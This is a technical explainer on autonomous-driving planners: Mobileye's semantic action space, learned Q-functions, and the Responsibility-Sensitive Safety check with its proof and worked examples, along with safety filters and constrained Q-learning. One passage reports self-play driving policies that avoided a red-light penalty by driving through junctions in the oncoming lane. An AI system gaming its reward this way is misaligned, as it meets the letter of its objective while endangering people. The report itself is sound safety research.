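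The same car could instead compare moving into the exit lane with staying in its current lane, each as a plan for the whole ten seconds. The values would then be 7 and 0, and errors of the same size would almost never reverse their order.

### The semantic action space

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore define Q over semantic actions. They compare these to the instructions a parent gives a teenager who has just got a licence, such as to follow the car in front or quickly overtake the one on the left. No parent would prescribe an acceleration of 0.8 m/s². Each semantic action combines four choices:

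- **A lateral goal.** The car can aim for one of 4 positions in each of up to 4 relevant lanes, which gives 16 goals.
- **A longitudinal goal.** The car can aim to be ahead of or behind any of 8 relevant cars, at one of 3 distances, which gives 48 goals. Another 10 are target speeds, and 2 are speed limits at particular points, such as zero at a stop line. The total is 60.
- **A mixing time.** There are 5 options for how the two movements overlap. For example, the car may begin braking halfway through its sideways movement.
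- **A level of aggressiveness.** There are 3 levels, each of which caps the acceleration and braking used to reach the goals.

This gives 16 × 60 × 5 × 3 = 14,400 actions, which the paper rounds to 10^4. The number does not depend on how far ahead the planner looks. Each additional relevant car adds 6 longitudinal goals, and therefore 1,440 actions, whereas in the table it would multiply the number of states by a million.

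Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that this small menu covers everything the car needs to do. On an empty road, they reason, a car only needs to choose a position and a speed. In traffic it must also negotiate with other cars, and goals defined relative to those cars are enough for that. The menu need not contain the ideal path for the full ten seconds, since the car will follow only the beginning of the path before planning again.

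This is a plausibility argument, and later work gives some reason to test it. *SparseDriveV2* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studied planners that score a fixed set of trajectories taken from human driving. Enlarging an existing planner's set from 1,024 trajectories to 16,384 raised its benchmark score from 85.0 to 87.4. The score was still rising at that point, but doubling the set again exceeded the available memory. The gains therefore continued up to about the set size proposed in 2017, though the comparison isn't exact, because a goal like "behind car 3" adapts to the scene and a fixed trajectory does not. The paper's own planner combines 1,024 paths with 256 speed profiles, for 262,144 trajectories. It scores paths and speeds separately, discards most of them, and examines only the best combinations in detail. The scores are not Q-values, because they predict measures such as closeness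 to human driving and compliance with traffic rules, but this planner also chooses the option with the highest score.

### From manoeuvre to trajectory

The planner uses formulas to turn a semantic action into a trajectory, so this step needs no search. To reach a lateral goal, the car accelerates sideways and then decelerates. If it does both at rate a, moving a distance d takes 2√(d/a) seconds. A 3.5 m lane change takes 5.3 seconds at a gentle 0.5 m/s² and 2.6 seconds at 2 m/s². Similar formulas cover the longitudinal goals. For instance, if the goal is to follow two seconds behind another car at 30 m/s, the gap is 60 m. This is 18 m more than the safe distance in the earlier example, so the car would stay well clear of a dangerous situation.

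The resulting trajectory covers about ten seconds. The simplest score for it is the average reward along the way:

(1/T) [ r(s_1, a_1) + r(s_2, a_2) + … + r(s_T, a_T) ]

The reward may depend on the distances to other cars, the difference from the desired speed, the route and ride comfort. Scoring all 14,400 manoeuvres over ten seconds in steps of 0.1 seconds takes 14,400 × 100 = 1.44 million reward calculations. A brute-force search over accelerations for the same ten seconds would have to consider 100^100 = 10^200 sequences. A separate check excludes unsafe manoeuvres, and the planner chooses the highest-scoring one that remains.

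To calculate these trajectories, the planner must predict how others will move, and its predictions will often be wrong. It may assume that the driver behind will ease off after a lane change. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues deal with this by repeating the whole calculation every 100 milliseconds, so if the driver speeds up instead, the next plan starts from the new situation. A car at 30 m/s travels 3 m in that time, about 1% of the path it has planned. The planner uses the rest of the path mainly to evaluate that first part.

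Frequent replanning makes each score an approximation, because the score is for completing the manoeuvre, but the planner can choose a different one 0.1 seconds later. This approximation keeps the differences between manoeuvres clear. If the scores included the option to switch, "stay in this lane" would again be worth nearly as much as "move into the exit lane", because the car could still change lanes at the next step.

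### The slow truck

The average reward works badly when a manoeuvre's benefit comes only after the trajectory has ended. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a car following a slow truck towards an exit. The car could stay behind the truck, or overtake it and return to the exit lane in time.

Suppose the truck is travelling at 20 m/s, the car's target speed is 30 m/s, and the exit is 1,200 m ahead. The reward at each moment is the car's speed divided by 30, minus 0.5 whenever the car is outside the exit lane. Staying behind the truck scores 0.67. Overtaking takes ten seconds and scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 during that time, ignoring the time needed to speed up, so the planner stays behind the truck. But the car would be past the truck after 300 m and could drive the remaining 900 m in the exit lane at 30 m/s. Over the 40 seconds to the exit, overtaking averages (10 × 0.5 + 30 × 1)/40 = 0.875.

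The planner therefore needs an estimate of what the situation will be worth when the manoeuvre ends, and this is where a learned Q-function would help. Reinforcement learning has a standard way to define one for actions that last several steps, which researchers call options. De Cooman and Suykens (2025), in *Learning to Drive Safely with Hybrid Options*, give the equation for an option o that lasts d steps:

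Q(s_t, o) = E[ r_t + γ r_{t+1} + … + γ^(d−1) r_{t+d−1} + γ^d max Q(s_{t+d}, o′) ]

Here E is the expected value, and the maximum is over the options o′ available when o ends. In the truck example, the first d rewards cover the overtaking and the last term is the value of being ahead of the truck with 900 m to go. The discount factor γ has to suit the time step. At ten steps a second, a reward ten seconds away keeps less than a thirty-thousandth of its value with γ = 0.9, but about 37% with γ = 0.99.

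Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues expected such a function to be learnable because semantic actions differ clearly in value and the planner needs to look only a few actions ahead. They also hoped that, after training on many kinds of road, engineers would not have to tune the evaluation by hand for each one. The paper defines this Q-function and argues for learning it, but reports no trained or verified Q-learner.

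### Learned manoeuvre selection since then

The paper's proposed split between learning and conventional methods has become common. *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (Hu, Chang and Wang, 2025) selected 641 papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that, for safety reasons, planners meant for real vehicles mostly use learning only to choose manoeuvres and paths, then compute the detailed motion with conventional methods.

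De Cooman and Suykens built something close to the missing Q-learner. They used deep constrained Q-learning to train a network to drive on simulated motorways, using longitudinal and lateral manoeuvres with built-in safety and comfort limits. Their best planners were hybrids that combined discrete manoeuvres with a continuous action. These outperformed planners that chose raw actions, which supports the 2017 argument, but it also means that choosing only from discrete manoeuvres was not the best design. Their planner also selects a new manoeuvre only when the current one ends, whereas the 2017 design chooses again every 100 milliseconds.

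*Integrated Automated Car Following and Lane-changing control* (2026) uses another hybrid, a Q-network that chooses lane changes and accelerations together. In one simulated test, the gap in the next lane was large enough, but the car was not yet in position to enter it. MOBIL, a standard lane-change rule, would not have allowed the manoeuvre, but the trained planner adjusted its speed and then moved over. It had learned to do this because the designers gave an extra reward for changing lane whenever the car was outside its ideal lane.

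Once the actions are manoeuvres, however, learning may not be necessary. *Vec-QMDP* (Jin, Dong and colleagues, 2026) calculates Q-values by searching while the car drives. Its planner has 9 actions (3 paths with 3 sideways adjustments each), and a simple car-following formula sets the speed. Each action lasts two seconds and the planner looks eight seconds ahead, so there are at most 9^4 = 6,561 sequences for any one prediction of the traffic. The planner averages the values over many sampled predictions and takes the best action, all within milliseconds. On nuPlan, a large driving benchmark, it outperformed leading learned planners without any training data of its own. It is fast because it assumes that all uncertainty about other drivers disappears after the first action and that the other cars follow their predicted paths whatever the planner does, so it can't represent a driver who makes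 room.

Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *PlanRL*, tested the benefit of separating decisions from geometry. They changed a learned driver that controlled the steering and throttle directly so that it chose a target acceleration and sideways position, which a formula turned into a one-second trajectory. They trained it with a policy-gradient method, not Q-learning. In the CARLA simulator, driving scores rose by 5 to 11 points, and the share of routes completed without a serious incident rose by 8 to 19 points.

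Collision rates improved less consistently. In two tests in dense traffic, the new planner hit other vehicles less often than the old one, but over a larger set of 76 routes both had 0.31 such collisions per kilometre. Adding a hand-written emergency braking rule reduced the new planner's rate to 0.14, but the average share of each route it completed fell from 99% to 93%.

### What Mobileye says about its planner

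Mobileye put a learned planner on the road soon after the 2017 paper. In May 2018 its chief executive described a test fleet in Jerusalem in *If You Can Drive in Jerusalem You Can Drive (Almost) Anywhere* (Shashua, 2018). He wrote that the company had used reinforcement learning offline to train the component that proposes actions, aiming for an assertive, smooth and human-like driving style, and that a separate RSS layer rejected unsafe proposals. He called the software proprietary and did not say whether it used a Q-function.

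Mobileye now trains its driving policy by self-play, in which many simulated road users learn by driving among one another. The company calls the method Artificial Community Intelligence (*Prof. Amnon Shashua at CES 2026*, 2026). It places cars, pedestrians and buses on maps of real roads and simulates a description of the scene rather than camera images. Schwiger (2026), in *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems*, reports from an earnings call that the method is a form of multi-agent reinforcement learning and can simulate a billion hours of driving overnight.

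Simulating a billion hours of driving in one night is plausible. Gigaflow, the simulator in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, produces 42 years of driving experience per hour on one machine with eight graphics processors. At that rate, about 270 such machines would produce a billion hours in ten hours.

Mobileye also divides the car's decisions between a fast system and a slow one. The fast system handles immediate control and safety. The slow one, based on a vision-language model, interprets unusual scenes, such as a police officer blocking a lane. Schwiger explains that it may instruct the planner to avoid overtaking or to give way more readily, and the planner then computes trajectories with these new priorities. This keeps the 2017 idea of guiding the car by meaningful goals, but neither account mentions a Q-function or a set of 14,400 actions. Neither gives collision rates for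 the learned policy, so outsiders can't judge how well it drives without the safety layer.

Other companies have arrived at similar designs. Plus (2026), which develops self-driving trucks, also trains its planner by self-play. The planner proposes several trajectories, and a separate safety layer screens them.

Self-play research shows why a developer would want such a layer. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes policies that its researchers hope to use in Tartu, Estonia. The policies still collide and leave the road too often for real traffic, and they don't yield consistently at stop lines and crossings. Some learned to avoid the red-light penalty by driving through the junction in the oncoming lane. The networks have about 600,000 parameters, a tenth as many as Gigaflow's, and the researchers think larger ones may do better. They also propose a further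 penalty for entering a junction on red, because maximizing reward doesn't keep a planner out of the oncoming lane unless the reward covers it.

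## Checking each command before it is carried out

Mobileye's 2017 design relies on a run-time check, rather than the reward, to keep the car safe. The check sits between the planner and the controls and blocks any command that fails a fixed test. Other researchers call this kind of check a shield or a safety filter. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) defines a safety filter as an automatic mechanism that continuously monitors the state and modifies the intended action when it detects a risk.

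Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues set out the test and its proof in the October 2017 revision of the RSS paper. The October 2018 revision has fuller rules on distances and responses but omits both.

### Safe states and cautious commands

The car issues one command per time step, for example every 0.1 seconds. The argument rests on three definitions:

- The fallback manoeuvre is to brake as hard as the car can and steer until it points straight along the lane. The paper calls it the Default Emergency Policy. Its exact strength depends on the car and perhaps on the weather.
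- A state is safe if carrying out the fallback manoeuvre from it leads to no crash for which the car is to blame.
- A command is cautious if the next state will be safe whatever the other road users do in the meantime, as long as their commands belong to a set A of reasonable ones. Limits on braking, acceleration and sideways movement define this set.

A state that is safe in this sense may not feel safe to a passenger. A crash may even be unavoidable in such a state, as long as someone else would be to blame for it.

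### The theorem and its proof

Suppose that the car starts in a safe state. At every step it issues a cautious command, or carries out the fallback if no cautious command exists. The theorem states that the car will then never cause a crash. The printed proof is a single sentence, but the induction behind it goes like this:

1. The car's first state is safe by assumption.
2. Suppose the car is in a safe state and issues a cautious command. By definition, the next state is safe too.
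3. Suppose the car is in a safe state but has no cautious command available. It begins the fallback, which leads to no crash of its blame because the state is safe. After one step, the remainder of the same manoeuvre still leads to no such crash, so the new state is also safe.
4. Every state the car reaches is therefore safe. A state in which the car has just caused a crash can't count as safe, so the car never causes one.

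Step 3 implies that, from a safe state, the first command of the fallback is itself cautious. The car can therefore run out of cautious commands only if the planner's menu omits that command or the test is too crude to identify it as cautious.

The same induction works for other machines. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022), a survey of methods with hard safety guarantees, gives a general form of the induction that needs no particular fallback. An action counts as verified only if every state it could lead to meets the safety specification and offers at least one verified action. A system that starts with a verified action therefore always has another. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* proves a version without time steps. There is no collision if, at every moment, either an RSS condition holds or the car is carrying out a proper response that it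 began while the condition held.

### Why one step is enough

The check covers only the next command, but the theorem holds for a drive of any length because a state counts as safe only if the car can safely complete an emergency stop from it.

The planner's longer plans do not need to be checked. If it plans to spend ten seconds overtaking a lorry, the check tests only the first 0.1 seconds of the manoeuvre, followed by an imagined emergency stop. If the gap ahead of the lorry closes six seconds later, the check will block the move into it then. The car is never committed to finishing the manoeuvre, though having to abandon it may inconvenience the passengers.

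Checking only one step ahead can still take a lot of computation, because whether the next state is safe depends on everything another car could do while the autonomous car brakes to a stop. If the stop takes five seconds and the other car can choose from 100 commands every 0.1 seconds, it has 100^50 = 10^100 possible sequences. The check therefore needs shortcuts, such as the safe-distance formula for a car ahead in the same lane.

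### A worked check

A command passes if the gap at the end of the step will be at least the safe distance for the two cars' new speeds, even if the front car brakes as hard as the assumptions allow. The 2017 text uses one braking limit for both cars. The example here keeps the later formula and the earlier values: a response time of 0.5 s, acceleration of up to 3 m/s² during that time, and braking of at least 6 m/s² for the rear car and at most 8 m/s² for the front car.

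Both cars are travelling at 30 m/s, the gap is 45 m and the time step is 0.1 s. If the front car brakes at 8 m/s², it covers 2.96 m during the step and slows to 29.2 m/s. The planner's favourite command is to accelerate at 2 m/s². The autonomous car would cover 3.01 m and reach 30.2 m/s, leaving a gap of 45 + 2.96 − 3.01 = 44.95 m. The safe distance at the new speeds is

30.2 × 0.5 + ½ × 3 × 0.5² + (30.2 + 1.5)²/(2 × 6) − 29.2²/(2 × 8) = 45.93 m

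The gap would be almost a metre too small, so the command fails. The same calculation for other commands gives these results:

| Command | Gap after the step | Safe distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 44.95 m | 45.93 m | Fails |
| Accelerate at 0.3 m/s² | 44.96 m | 44.95 m | Passes |
| Hold speed | 44.96 m | 44.77 m | Passes |
| Brake at 6 m/s² | 44.99 m | 41.35 m | Passes |

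The front car will probably not brake in the next tenth of a second. If both cars keep their speed, the gap is still 45 m at the next step, and the command to hold speed passes the check again. If the front car instead brakes at its limit and keeps braking, only commands that brake at about 4.9 m/s² or harder pass the next check.

The one-step margin also affects normal following. When two cars are travelling at 30 m/s, a gap of 41.8 m or more is safe, but a command to hold that speed passes the check only if the gap is at least 44.8 m. The extra 3 m allows for the speed the front car could lose before the next decision.

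A command that fails the check would not necessarily have been dangerous. If the autonomous car accelerated at 2 m/s² and then immediately began braking at 6 m/s², 22.7 m would be enough. The formula requires 45.93 m because it includes a half-second response time during which the car keeps accelerating. The proof needs some of this allowance, since a car can react to a change only at its next step. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore assume that the response time is longer than the time step. In the example it is 0.4 seconds longer, which leaves time for computing and for the brakes to build up pressure.

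### Cars that could cut in

Cars in neighbouring lanes are harder to check because they can move sideways into the autonomous car's path. But the fallback manoeuvre is the same whatever the other vehicles do, so a state is unsafe only if some single vehicle could, during the stop, cause a crash for which the autonomous car would be to blame. The check can therefore examine the vehicles one at a time, which keeps it manageable.

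The 2017 version uses corridors to assign blame for a cut-in, whereas the 2018 version uses sideways distances. A car's corridor is a strip of road as wide as the car that extends ahead of it and behind it. A cut-in occurs when one car enters another's corridor. If this happens at an unsafe longitudinal distance and a crash follows, both cars are to blame, unless one was clearly closer to the centre of the lane and was not moving sideways significantly faster than the other, in which case that car is not to blame.

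Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a command is cautious towards a car outside the corridor ahead if no unsafe cut-in for which the autonomous car is to blame can happen at any moment until the autonomous car has stopped. Their algorithm tests one such moment, t seconds ahead, in two stages.

The first stage checks longitudinal feasibility. The algorithm calculates the range of positions along the road that the other car could occupy at time t, from braking at its limit to accelerating at its limit. If this whole range is at a safe distance ahead of or behind the autonomous car, no unsafe cut-in is possible at that moment and the test ends. Otherwise the test continues to the lateral stage.

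Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s. The autonomous car holds its speed for one step and then brakes at 6 m/s². After one second it has covered 27.6 m and slowed to 24.6 m/s. A car in the next lane that began 60 m ahead could then be only 58.4 m ahead and travelling at 22 m/s. The safe distance at those speeds is 39.2 m, so there is no risk at that moment, even after subtracting the lengths of the cars. If the other car began 20 m ahead, it could be only 18.4 m ahead after one second, and the algorithm would have to examine that car's sideways movement.

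The autonomous car can be to blame for the cut-in only if the other car's sideways speed towards it is below a certain limit. The lateral feasibility stage uses coordinates in which this limit is zero, and calculates whether the other car could move far enough sideways and come to rest laterally by time t. If the other car is still moving sideways in these coordinates when it arrives, the other car is at fault.

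Let the other car start at lateral position x₀ with sideways speed v, and let a be its greatest sideways acceleration. It gets furthest by accelerating for as long as it can and then decelerating at the same rate. The accelerating phase lasts

t_top = ½ (t − v/a)

and the car ends at

x_max = x₀ + 2 (v t_top + ½ a t_top²) + v²/(2a)

The algorithm returns "non-feasible" if t_top is negative, because the car cannot lose its sideways speed in time, or if x_max is short of the autonomous car's corridor, because the car cannot get there. A car that starts with no sideways speed can move at²/4 sideways, which is 1 m in two seconds at 1 m/s². If it didn't have to stop moving sideways, it could cover twice that distance.

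The theorem guarantees that if the algorithm returns "non-feasible", the autonomous car cannot be to blame for an unsafe cut-in at that moment. Its proof shows that any other way of moving that far sideways and coming to rest in time would exceed the assumed acceleration limit. To cover the whole stop, the check repeats the test at closely spaced moments and uses a slightly longer response time to allow for the intervals between them. A five-second stop requires about 50 tests for each neighbouring car, and each test takes only a little arithmetic.

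The check rejects a command whenever the result is "feasible", even though this does not prove that a dangerous cut-in exists, so some rejections will be unnecessary. For instance, the algorithm uses the other car's diagonal as its width, in case the car is at an angle, so it treats a car 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide as about 4.8 m wide.

Hidden road users need a similar test, in which one comes into view at the next step and the autonomous car immediately begins the fallback. For a pedestrian behind a parked car, the test uses the shortest path to the autonomous car and the highest speed that the assumptions allow. Under the 2017 rules, a car that has completely stopped is not to blame for a collision with a pedestrian, so a command passes if the car would be stationary before the pedestrian could reach it.

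### What happens to a rejected command

The 2017 planner builds the check into its Q-function by setting Q(s, a) = −∞ for every command that is not cautious. It then chooses the command with the highest value as usual, or carries out the fallback if every value is −∞. Krasowski and colleagues call this approach action masking, because it hides the unsafe actions from the planner. They distinguish it from methods that change the planner's command after it has chosen one.

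The three methods give different results for the acceleration of 2 m/s² in the worked example. With masking, the planner takes the best of the remaining commands, which might be to hold its speed. Action projection finds the closest acceptable command, here an acceleration of about 0.32 m/s². Action replacement substitutes a separate action, such as full braking. Projection works well for accelerations but is awkward for semantic actions, since there is no obvious way to measure the distance between "overtake car 2" and "follow car 3".

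A large penalty cannot replace −∞, because a large enough reward could outweigh it. *AutoAgent0* (2026), which compares several ways of supervising a learned driving system, describes a failure of this kind. Animals were crossing the road and an RSS monitor requested braking, but the component that selected between proposals kept the original plan, which had a higher score. The car braked too late to avoid a collision. The monitor had correctly detected the danger but could not override the plan, whereas the theorem assumes that the check's decision is final.

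### The same guarantee for every planner

Written out with its conditions, the theorem has this form:

*For every planner π: if the car starts in a safe state, the rules cover the situations it meets, its description of the scene is correct, and other road users stay within the set A, then the car causes no crash when π drives it through the check.*

The conditions place no requirement on π, and neither they nor the proof depends on the reward, the training data or the accuracy of the Q-function. If an engineer replaced every finite Q-value with a random number, the unsafe commands would still have the value −∞, the car would still fall back when no other command remained, and the theorem would still hold. It would also hold for a planner designed to propose the most dangerous command it could find.

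A developer can therefore retrain the planner every week without proving the theorem again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give this as the reason a system can include a learned component at all. For the same reason, the theorem is not evidence that the planner was trained well.

The design can be useful even if the rules do not cover every situation. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* recommends using an incomplete set of rules and relying on the planner in situations they do not cover. There the theorem does not guarantee safety, so the quality of the planner matters for safety again.

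*A Real-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) tested its filter with a deliberately weak planner, a reinforcement-learning policy that had not finished training. In four simulated traffic scenarios, the policy averaged 28.6, 26.2, 11.0 and 7.0 collisions per 30-second run without the filter and none with it. Like RSS, the filter works without a good planner, but it uses a control barrier function, which turns limits on the car's state into limits on its commands.

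An older experiment shows both what a random planner does to the ride and what happens when the check is not a proved one. *Lane Change Decision-making through Deep Reinforcement Learning with Rule-based Constraints* (2019) put hand-written collision-avoidance rules around a random lane-changing policy and around a deep Q-network:

| Planner | Average lane changes | Test episodes without a collision |
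|---|---|---|
| Random, with the rules | 152.6 | 60% |
| Q-network alone | 37.4 | 20% |
| Q-network, with the rules | 8.8 | 80% |

With the same rules, the random planner was only 5% slower than the Q-network, but it changed lanes 17 times as often. The rules helped the Q-network a great deal but did not prevent every collision, so the choice of planner still affected safety. With a proved check whose assumptions held, neither planner would have caused a crash, and the two would have differed only in speed and lane changes.

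### Progress

The theorem excludes a bad event but does not require any good event to happen. A parked car meets its guarantee, as does a car that drives to the end of a slip road, finds no safe gap and waits there all day.

The fallback itself can create this kind of problem. It leaves the car stationary and parallel to the lane, but not necessarily centred in it. A car that begins the manoeuvre halfway through a lane change could come to rest on the line between two lanes. The theorem doesn't cover how the car starts moving again.

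Goal-aware RSS extends RSS to guarantee progress as well as safety. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) gives the example of a car that must cross two lanes of traffic and stop at a given point on the roadside. Obeying the original RSS rules is necessary but not sufficient, because the car can keep every distance safe and still miss its stopping place. Goal-aware RSS divides the task into adjusting speed to fit between two cars, changing lanes and stopping. It then works backwards from the last stage, setting a condition for starting each one. The condition must ensure that the car can finish that stage safely and in a state from which it can start the next.

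*Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* states such results in the form [P] α [Q] : S. This means that if condition P holds at the start, then the control program α finishes, the goal Q holds at the end, and the safety condition S holds throughout. The 2017 theorem has a counterpart to the safety condition S but not to the goal Q. The stronger result requires engineers to derive the conditions separately for each kind of task.

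### Comfort

A check can also make the ride unpleasant. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* observes that most existing filters leave a command alone until it crosses a threshold and then override it completely. Suppose a planner behind a car at a steady 30 m/s always proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s², and the check replaces each rejected command with one step of braking at 6 m/s². Once the car has reached the minimum allowed gap, it will have to brake in one step out of every four to keep its average speed constant. The passengers would feel the brakes two or three times a second, even though the theorem would still hold. Returning control to the planner only after the gap has grown by some margin would make the switching less frequent.

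Yan, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving*, attribute such jolts to switching between very different controllers, such as a learned policy and a set of rules. Their design instead uses up to 11 deep Q-networks for keeping and changing lanes, and a safe-distance rule determines which are active. This may well be smoother, but the 2017 proof requires a fallback whose effect engineers can calculate in advance, and another neural network doesn't provide that.

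According to *Vision Zero*, a car can use a different braking profile and keep all the formal guarantees of RSS, provided that the safe distance is recalculated to match. The fallback could therefore be gentler, but the car would need a longer gap. If the rear car in the example braked at 4 m/s² instead of 6, its safe distance at 30 m/s would rise from 41.8 m to 83.2 m. On a busy motorway, other drivers would keep moving into a gap of that size.

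### How often the fallback is needed

The theorem does not limit how often the fallback is used. But when one car follows another, and the front car brakes at 8 m/s² and the rear car at 6 m/s², the safe distance shrinks by 0.45 m more per step than the gap does, with the values used here. Braking at 6 m/s² therefore always passes the check when the current distance is safe. If the planner can choose this braking rate, the car in front cannot force the fallback without breaking the assumptions.

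At a gap of 60 m, or two seconds, every acceleration in the example's range passes the check. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues mean the safety constraints to apply in extreme cases, and they expect the planner's preference for comfort to keep the car well away from those cases. This expectation about the trained planner needs its own evidence, such as the number of interventions per hour of driving.

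Frequent emergency braking would be uncomfortable, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues regard needless full braking as dangerous at high speed with another car close behind. If the driver behind was following too closely, the resulting crash would not contradict the theorem, because that driver would be to blame. The 2018 duties also forbid a car to brake harder than a_max,brake, so an engineer who combines them with the 2017 fallback has to cap the fallback's braking at that value, 8 m/s² in the example. Otherwise, the autonomous car could be responsible for being hit from behind.

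A check based on the worst case cannot avoid some unnecessary interventions. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) applied a different filter to a learned controller for several vehicles at a junction. In 100 test cases, the filter eliminated every collision, but it also intervened in some cases where no collision would have occurred.

Learning can reduce intervention without weakening the safety guarantee. A conventional filter makes the smallest correction that is enough now, even if this leads to larger corrections later. *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026) trains a network to estimate how much correction will be needed in future, and the filter considers this estimate when choosing among safe commands. In 100 collision-avoidance tests, average intervention effort fell by about half, with similar results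 from three separately trained networks. The original safety conditions apply whatever the network predicts, so a poor estimate can't make the filter unsafe under its assumptions. It can, however, cancel the reduction in intervention, which the method does not guarantee.

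## Training the planner with the safety check in place

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argued in 2016 that subtracting a large penalty from a planner's reward for each crash can't produce the very low crash rates that driving requires. A penalty large enough to matter makes the reward too noisy to learn from.

### Why a crash penalty is not enough

Suppose a planner is learning to overtake. The total reward for a drive, or return, is between −1 and 1 if the car doesn't crash, depending on how smoothly it drives and whether it overtakes. A crash gives a return of −C. If crashes have probability p, they lower the average return by about pC.

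A reckless policy that completes more overtakes might earn 0.2 more reward on each crash-free drive. If it crashes once in a million drives, a penalty of 1,000 is far too small to offset that gain, as in the earlier overtaking example. To rule out crashes at this rate, the penalty C has to be much larger than 1/p, which is a million here.

With C = 10^7, crashes cost 10 on average, and the reckless policy is clearly worse. But the variance of the return R is now enormous:

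Var(R) ≥ pC² − (pC + 1 − p)² ≈ pC² = 10^−6 × 10^14 = 10^8

The standard deviation is therefore about 10,000, while ordinary returns differ by 2 at most. Estimating one policy's average return with a standard error of 0.1 would take about 10^10 drives. The paper's example is a crash probability of 10^−9, which requires a penalty well over a billion and gives an even larger variance.

A common way to reduce such noise is to subtract a baseline, an estimate of the typical return, from each result. This doesn't help much here, because the baseline depends on the same rare crashes and is just as hard to estimate. A planner that learns only from experience also needs about 1/p drives, on average, before it encounters a crash.

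Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues made the variance argument for policy gradients, but Q-learning has a similar problem. With the learning rate of 0.1 from the earlier example, one crash lowers the estimate for an action by about a million. After some 150 further tries without a crash, the estimate is back to within about 0.1 of its old value. The estimate should include a deduction of 10 for crashes, but the deduction it actually includes is almost never close to 10. A smaller learning rate averages over more tries but needs correspondingly more experience.

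The argument applies to a penalty given only for crashes. Designers can also penalize close calls, which happen often enough for the planner to learn from them, but a low average number of close calls does not put a limit on the probability of a crash.

### Learned desires and fixed constraints

The 2016 paper addresses this problem by taking safety out of the reward. A learned policy chooses a set of "desires", and an optimizer that is not learned turns them into a trajectory. The desires are a target speed, one of seven sideways positions (the centres of four lanes and the boundaries between them), and a label for every other vehicle: give way to it, take way from it or keep an offset from it.

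The optimizer plans one second ahead in steps of 0.1 seconds and looks for the trajectory that best fits the desires. If the label is "give way", for instance, the car should reach the point where their paths cross at least half a second after the other vehicle, and the penalty grows with any shortfall. Hard constraints exclude trajectories that leave the road or come close to another vehicle's predicted position at about the same time. No reward can outweigh these constraints, so the learned part only has to handle comfort and negotiation.

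These constraints are weaker than RSS because they rely on a prediction of where other drivers will go. If one of them does something else, a trajectory can satisfy every constraint and still end in a collision. RSS replaced the prediction with worst-case limits a year later.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues tested the design on a double merge, where cars enter from both sides and some from each side must cross to the other. Each car learns its target side 300 m before the merging area, which is 100 m long. At 16 m/s and ten decisions a second, one attempt takes about 250 decisions, and the variance of the policy gradient grows with that number. They therefore arranged the decisions in a graph, from whether to change lane down to the labels for individual vehicles. The planner could then learn the low-level choices from episodes of 20 to 30 steps.

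The networks first learned to imitate human drivers, then improved through self-play, using policy gradients rather than Q-learning. One group of simulated cars learned while the other drove with a fixed policy, and the groups swapped roles over ten rounds. The software and much of the data were proprietary, and the paper calls the result a demonstration rather than a reproducible experiment. It includes videos but no crash rates or comparison with another planner, so readers can't tell how much the hard constraints contributed.

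### Masking, replacement and projection during training

A safety check can remove unsafe actions before the planner chooses (masking), substitute another action for an unsafe choice (replacement), or change an unsafe choice to the nearest safe action (projection). All three can keep the car safe while the planner learns, but they give the planner different experience to learn from.

Krasowski and colleagues point out that projection makes the planner try actions on the edge of the safe set disproportionately often, because it moves every unsafe choice to that edge. Replacing unsafe actions with a fixed emergency action gives the planner a lot of practice at emergency braking. If the check instead picks a safe action at random, the planner explores more widely but makes less use of what it has learned. Masking keeps the same exploration method but gives it fewer actions to choose from.

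Masking can require more computation, because the check may have to test every action. The 2017 design has 14,400 manoeuvres, so testing them all ten times a second would take 144,000 tests a second. A Q-learning planner can avoid most of these tests by checking actions from the highest Q-value down and stopping at the first that passes, which gives the same choice as masking.

Lane-changing planners have used both masking and replacement. *DRNet* (2023) gives each action a weight of 0 if it is potentially dangerous and 1 if it is safe, and applies the weights to the Q-values before taking the maximum. Simply multiplying each Q-value by its weight would give forbidden actions a value of zero, so one could be chosen over a safe action with a negative value. The 2017 design avoids this by giving forbidden actions a value of −∞. In *Lane Change Decision-Making through Deep Reinforcement Learning*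 (2021), a Q-network proposes a lane change. If the expected trajectories conflict, a lower-level controller rejects the change and the car continues on its current trajectory. This check assumes that neighbouring cars keep their speed and lane, so it doesn't protect against one that accelerates into the gap.

Krasowski and colleagues compared the three methods on balancing a pendulum and stabilizing a simulated drone, with five learning algorithms and ten runs of each. All three prevented every safety violation, while the unprotected learners still committed some after training had converged. On the drone task, replacement earned the highest reward on average. With projection, small numerical errors could leave the optimizer without a solution. For discrete actions, which include driving manoeuvres, they found masking easy to implement and effective. Neither task involves other road users,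 so the ranking may not hold for driving.

### Q-learning over safe actions only

A developer could train a Q-function without any check and mask unsafe actions only when the car drives. The car would be just as safe, but it might drive badly, because its Q-values would count on actions that the check will later block. Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Constrained Q-learning*, correct this by restricting the maximum in the update:

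Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ], with the maximum over the safe actions a′ in s′

They give a small example in which a planner chooses between two routes. The upper route leads to a second choice, between an unsafe path worth 3 and a safe path worth 1. The lower route is safe and worth 2. Ordinary Q-learning values the upper route at 3. If the mask applies only during driving, the planner takes the upper route, the mask blocks the unsafe path, and the planner gets 1. The restricted update values the upper route at 1, so the planner takes the lower route and gets 2.

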